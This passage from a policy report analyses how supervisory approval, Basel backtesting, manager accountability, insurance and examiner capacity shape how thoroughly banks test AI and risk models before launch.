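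| Lawsuits and insurance | Partly, since insurance cover varies | Slowly, through court documents | The firm or its insurer | No, but the cost may come years later |
| The FCA's AI Live Testing | No, firms volunteer | Yes, the FCA takes part | The firm and its customers | Yes, by not applying |

Supervisors' approval, backtesting and hard limits hold up best when costs are cut. All three apply to systems whose output is a number that an outsider can check. Chatbots, claims tools and most AI agents have to rely on the weaker safeguards.

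### Permission before use

A bank that trades in markets can calculate how much capital it needs with a standard formula or, if its supervisor agrees, with its own model. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, sets the international rules, which member countries write into their own law.

The general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* require a bank to get explicit approval before it uses its own model to calculate capital requirements for market risk. The supervisor approves a model only if it has a record of reasonable accuracy and the bank has enough skilled staff in trading, risk control and audit. The supervisor can also require a period of live testing. The bank needs approval for significant changes to the model too, and a unit separate from the developers must validate it at least once a year. The rules make no exception for urgent business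 needs, so a manager with a deadline cannot launch the model first and finish the validation later.

A supervisor's threat to refuse a bank permission to use its own model is believable because the bank can keep trading with the standard formula. A threat to block a chatbot would be similarly believable if the bank still had a call centre, but not if it had already dismissed the staff.

However, supervisors approved the German banks' credit models described earlier, and those models still predicted too few defaults every year. Approval before use also cannot prevent a model from getting worse afterwards.

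One response is to stop using banks' own estimates to set capital requirements. In March 2026, the US banking agencies proposed that banks with at least $700bn in assets use a single capital calculation, with standardised methods for credit risk, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). A low default estimate would then no longer reduce a bank's capital requirement, though banks would still use their own models to decide whom to lend to. For market risk, a bank could use its own models only with approval and only on trading desks where those models are robust enough, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has also planned to grant permission desk by desk.

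Prior approval would be hard to extend to every AI system. If 100 banks each launched 60 systems a year and an examiner spent four weeks on each, the reviews would take 24,000 weeks of work a year, which would require about 600 full-time examiners. A supervisor would have to limit approval to a small number of systems that could do serious harm.

### How Basel backtesting works

After approval, the bank has to keep comparing its model's forecasts with actual results. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses value at risk (VaR) at 99% confidence and counts any day with a larger loss as an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should have two or three exceptions.

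The supervisor sets the capital requirement by multiplying the model's measure of risk by a number that depends on how many exceptions there were. If the measure is $2bn, a multiplier of 1.5 gives a requirement of $3bn, and a multiplier of 2.0 gives $4bn. The probabilities below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The flawed model in the last column has exceptions on 3% of days instead of 1%.

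| Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance with an accurate model | Chance with the flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | less than 0.1% | 22.1% |

An accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions, so a bank can incur a penalty through bad luck. No single cut-off would reliably separate accurate models from flawed ones, so the Committee raises the penalty gradually and treats ten exceptions as almost certain proof of a problem.

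The multiplier is meant to cancel what a bank gains by understating its risk. Five exceptions in 250 days mean the model covers 98% of days instead of the intended 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, VaR at 99% is about 1.14 times VaR at 98%, and the multiplier rises by about the same proportion, from 1.5 to 1.7. Ten exceptions mean 96% coverage, so VaR should be a third higher, and the multiplier also rises by a third.

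The multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions, so a large enough underestimate of risk still lowers a bank's capital requirement. A bank whose model reported half the true risk would need only two-thirds of the correct capital, even at a multiplier of 2.0. The threat of losing permission to use the model is a stronger deterrent. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to the standard formula. If a desk's VaR were half its proper level and its losses were normally distributed, it would have about 31 exceptions a year and lose its model after about five months, which is still a long time to take too much risk.

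Another test checks that the model describes the desk's real positions. The bank compares the daily profits and losses from its risk model with those from the systems the desk uses to value its trades. If the rank correlation between the two is below 0.70, the desk must use the standard formula.

### Why few AI systems have a daily score

Backtesting works for market risk because the outcome is known the next day and depends largely on market prices. A bank cannot improve its score by leaving out unfavorable records, because a day without a value-at-risk (VaR) figure or a profit figure counts as an exception. A published table sets the penalty, so the bank has less room to negotiate it.

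Results for a credit model arrive much later. Many loans also default together in a recession, so 250 loans provide less information than 250 independent results. A chatbot produces thousands of answers a day, but nobody knows how many are wrong until someone grades them. Fraud detection is closer to trading because customers often report a stolen payment within weeks.

A supervisor could create a similar score for a chatbot by having an independent team grade 250 randomly chosen conversations each quarter. If the acceptable rate of serious errors were 1%, the probabilities in the Basel table would apply unchanged. A chatbot with a 3% error rate would have an 87% chance of making five or more errors in the sample. At three minutes per conversation, grading would take about 12 hours. The penalty could be a limit on how many customers can use the chatbot, which would cost the bank money without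 shutting the service down. The main difficulty is getting graders to agree on what counts as a serious error.

### Making senior managers accountable

Shareholders bear a capital penalty, while the manager who chose the launch date may keep a bonus. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is meant to correct this. Banks, insurers and most other financial firms must name the person responsible for each main part of the business, and regulators have to approve the most senior people. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

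The strength of the deterrent depends on how often regulators act. Suppose a manager will earn a £50,000 bonus for launching on time, and skipping tests raises the chance of a serious failure by five percentage points. If regulators punish managers after one failure in five, a £100,000 fine, which is larger than the one imposed on TSB's former chief information officer, has an expected cost of only £1,000. Adding a ban that cost the manager £2m in lost earnings would raise the expected cost to £21,000, still less than the bonus. If regulators acted after every failure, the fine and ban together would have an expected cost of £105,000.

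Managers may fear punishment more than this calculation suggests. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), a few respondents said that the meaning of "reasonable steps" was unclear, and that this slowed decisions and made managers reluctant to use AI, especially more advanced models, for fear of personal repercussions. This is some evidence that the regime restrains launches, but 52 of the 67 respondents were not regulated firms, and they included technology companies and start-ups that would benefit from faster adoption.

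Personal accountability can also delay useful systems. One firm told the FCA that people expect AI to be perfect or nearly perfect, even when it does better than a person could. Suppose a bank's staff give wrong answers 4% of the time and its chatbot 2%. Customers would get more wrong answers while the bank waited for a chatbot with a 0.1% error rate, but a manager responsible for the chatbot and not the call centre might still prefer to wait.

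### Lawsuits and insurance

Lawsuits can also make firms pay for poor testing. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The 2021 number was probably very low, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and the figure is not limited to financial firms.

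The article also notes that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover for AI. Some insurers have begun to add explicit exclusions for AI losses to business policies. It is hard to find out how many financial firms have accepted these exclusions, because the policies are private contracts. A filing with a US state regulator shows that an insurer wants to be able to use an exclusion, but not that any bank has bought a policy containing it.

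An insurance exclusion can lead a firm to test more. In the earlier model of testing time, the baseline bank bears $100m of the loss from a failure and tests for 11.9 weeks. If insurance paid half of the $100m, and the premium did not depend on testing, the bank would test for 7.3 weeks. With an exclusion, it would bear the full $100m again and test for 11.9 weeks.

An insurer could give a bank a reason to test its AI properly without leaving it uninsured against AI losses. If the insurer examined the bank's tests and charged more when they were weak, the bank would save on premiums by testing properly. The insurer would also be an outside reviewer with its own money at risk, which most AI systems don't have. An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage has no reason to examine the tests. More exclusions would therefore leave banks with a larger share of any loss but remove a possible inspector.

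Liability and exclusions give a firm little reason to test for longer if it could not cover the losses from a failure. A lender with $40m of capital can lose at most $40m, even if a failure costs its customers far more. If its other costs matched the baseline bank's, it would test for 5.8 weeks.

### Cheaper tests and the risk of replacing good ones

Supervisors can also try to make testing easier. In the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, firms test AI systems in real use, with help from the regulator and Advai, a company that specialises in automated testing. Seven firms joined the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) announced eight more for the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. The second group's projects include AI agents that make payments and tools that detect money laundering. Its testing runs from April to the end of 2026, and an evaluation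 is due in early 2027.

Respondents to the FCA's proposal said firms might want help because validating each model is expensive, partly due to the computing power needed and partly because the tests are hard to repeat. Another reason they gave was that some trial projects work technically but never reach customers, because firms are unsure about the rules and lack skills. They also warned that a model may behave very differently in use than in tests, which is the main argument for live testing.

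The programme will have little effect on competition while it has room for only a few volunteers. Respondents wanted it kept separate from the FCA's supervision of firms. This separation would encourage firms to be open about problems, but a supervisor who never saw the results could not use them to stop a bad launch.

Cheaper testing has little effect in the earlier model. The baseline bank pays $0.1m a week for testing and $0.4m a week for delay, so halving the price of testing would only extend it from 11.9 weeks to 12.6. Faster tests would reduce risk much more. If each week removed risk at twice the rate, the bank would test for just 8.3 weeks, but the risk of serious failure at launch would fall from 3.3% to 1.7%. Shorter testing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a bank has become less careful.

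Automated tests do harm if managers use them to replace all other tests. Suppose half of the baseline system's 20% risk comes from simple flaws that an automated suite finds in one week, and half comes from unusual situations that it never finds. A bank that launches after the automated tests alone carries a 10% risk, three times the baseline of 3.3% at launch. If it continues with its usual tests, it needs another 7.3 weeks to reach 3.3%, but still launches 3.6 weeks earlier than it would have without the automated suite.

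Banks could also share test questions. Some respondents suggested that standard evaluation methods would help firms deal with AI vendors. If 50 banks used the same model, they could each pay $10,000 toward a shared $500,000 test suite. But if they relied on that suite alone, they would all miss the same flaws, so each bank would still need its own private questions.

### Fewer examiners and narrower examinations

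Most of these safeguards need a supervisor with the time and authority to enforce them, and US bank supervisors have been reducing both. According to Banking Dive, an October 2025 memo from Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, set out a plan to cut the supervision and regulation division from 500 employees to about 350 by the end of 2026. The cut applies to staff in Washington, but most of the Fed's examiners work for its regional banks. A letter to the Fed's chair about the plan, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites 2025 press reports of a planned 20% staff cut at a bank regulator and more than 200 withdrawn job offers to examiners.

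The Fed also told examiners to concentrate on material risks to a bank's business or balance sheet, and to let banks self-certify that they have dealt with some issues, according to Fortune (2025). Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, warned that weaker supervision has often preceded financial instability and that the staff cuts would slow the response to new risks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

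Small banks will see examiners less often. Since January 2026, the OCC has dropped community bank examination requirements that came only from its own policies (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Up to 188 more community banks may qualify for an examination every 18 months (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). To qualify, a bank must be well managed and well capitalised, and the OCC (2026) says the agencies will keep monitoring these banks remotely. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, is also limiting the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).

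A rule that the OCC and FDIC adopted in August 2026 may be the most important change for AI testing. Its effective date is 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Under the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners should prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. They can require a bank to correct an imprudent practice only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or presents a material risk to the deposit insurance fund. They can also act on substantive violations of law, including those with more than a minimal effect on customers.

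An examiner who finds that a bank skipped validating a chatbot may therefore have little power to act. For a bank with $20bn of capital, even a $200m loss from a failure would be only 1% of capital. The agencies will use a lower threshold for larger and riskier banks, and may look at harm to a single product. But if the failure falls below the threshold and breaks no law, the examiner can only make an observation, which the bank is free to ignore.

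The Federal Reserve and the other agencies promised not to criticise banks for ignoring the April 2026 model risk guidance, but kept the right to act on unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC and FDIC rule has since narrowed that exception by making such practices harder to establish. The Fed did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

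Examiners have been asking banks more questions about AI since June. They may learn more about testing but have less power to demand changes.

### Supervisors under pressure to be competitive

Supervisors also face competitive pressure. If one country requires more testing than another, some business may move, so each has a reason to require a little less. Since 2023, Britain's two main financial regulators have had a secondary legal objective of supporting the UK economy's international competitiveness and growth. One of them, the Financial Conduct Authority, has told the prime minister that it will avoid extra rules for AI and rely on existing ones.

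US supervisors make similar arguments. An OCC report quoted by the compliance software company Tandem (2026) supports generative and agentic AI as a way to keep banks of all sizes "relevant and competitive". According to the OCC (2026), Gould has linked the narrower approach to economic growth and to the hours banks spend on unnecessary requirements.

A country can pursue competitiveness without weakening testing, because a reputation for reliable financial services may attract customers. But a regulator that has to report on competitiveness may give more weight to the growth from a faster launch than to the losses from a bad one, because the growth shows up sooner.

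### Paperwork and safety

Supporters of the US changes argue that the old approach did more to produce paperwork than to improve safety. In *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks*, an older Risk.net article, a banker complained of "a tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance". Greg Baer, who leads the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, made much the same point in 2025 when he praised the Fed's new rules.

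Some of the earlier cases suggest that paperwork does not ensure proper testing. JPMorgan had a model review process when it approved an error-prone spreadsheet, and Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that left out what the rule required. Nobody checked either system properly. If validators spend half their time on reports that nobody reads, cutting those reports would let the same staff test more.

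Opponents told the OCC and FDIC that weak policies can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that banks might now weaken controls to raise profits. The agencies replied that opponents had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. They expect banks to keep operating prudently. They did not publish data that would settle the question, such as a comparison of examiners' findings about process with banks' later losses.

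The critics' argument is stronger for AI than for ordinary lending. Risky loans usually produce warning signs in a bank's accounts, but an untested chatbot may look profitable until it fails. Until then, a missing test record may be the only warning sign an examiner can find. Supervisors could require less paperwork and more direct evidence that the system works, for instance by giving the bank 50 test questions during an examination and watching the system answer them.

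### What a minimum testing period would do

A minimum testing period would be simple to check and would bind all the firms it covered. In the earlier model, a bank with a delay cost of $0.4m a week tests for 11.9 weeks, and one with a delay cost of $0.9m a week tests for 7.3 weeks. If a supervisor required ten weeks for important AI systems, the first bank would change nothing. The second would have to add 2.7 weeks, which would cut its risk of serious failure at launch from 6.7% to 4.5%.

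The extra weeks of testing would cost the bank $2.7m and prevent $4.4m of expected losses. The bank bears only half of those losses, so it would end up about $0.5m worse off, while customers and others would gain $2.2m. If the bank's delay cost was high because rivals were launching early, the true cost of the rule would be lower, since the rivals would have to wait too. For this to work, the minimum testing period would have to cover less regulated lenders that compete with banks.

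A minimum number of weeks does not guarantee good testing. If the bank tested for ten weeks but put in so little effort that each week removed risk at half the usual rate, it would launch with a 9.4% risk, which is higher than after 7.3 weeks of proper testing. The supervisor would have to specify the tests as well as the time, or have someone independent repeat a sample of the bank's tests.

Ten weeks of testing would also be wasteful for a low-risk tool. If an untested system had only a 1% chance of a serious failure, the baseline bank would spend $5m on testing and delay to prevent about $1.6m of expected losses. The minimum should apply only to high-risk systems, and someone other than the business line should decide which systems those are. Banks would sometimes need an exception, for example to deploy a new fraud filter during an attack. The supervisor could grant it within a day, limit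 how the bank uses the system, and set a date for finishing the tests.
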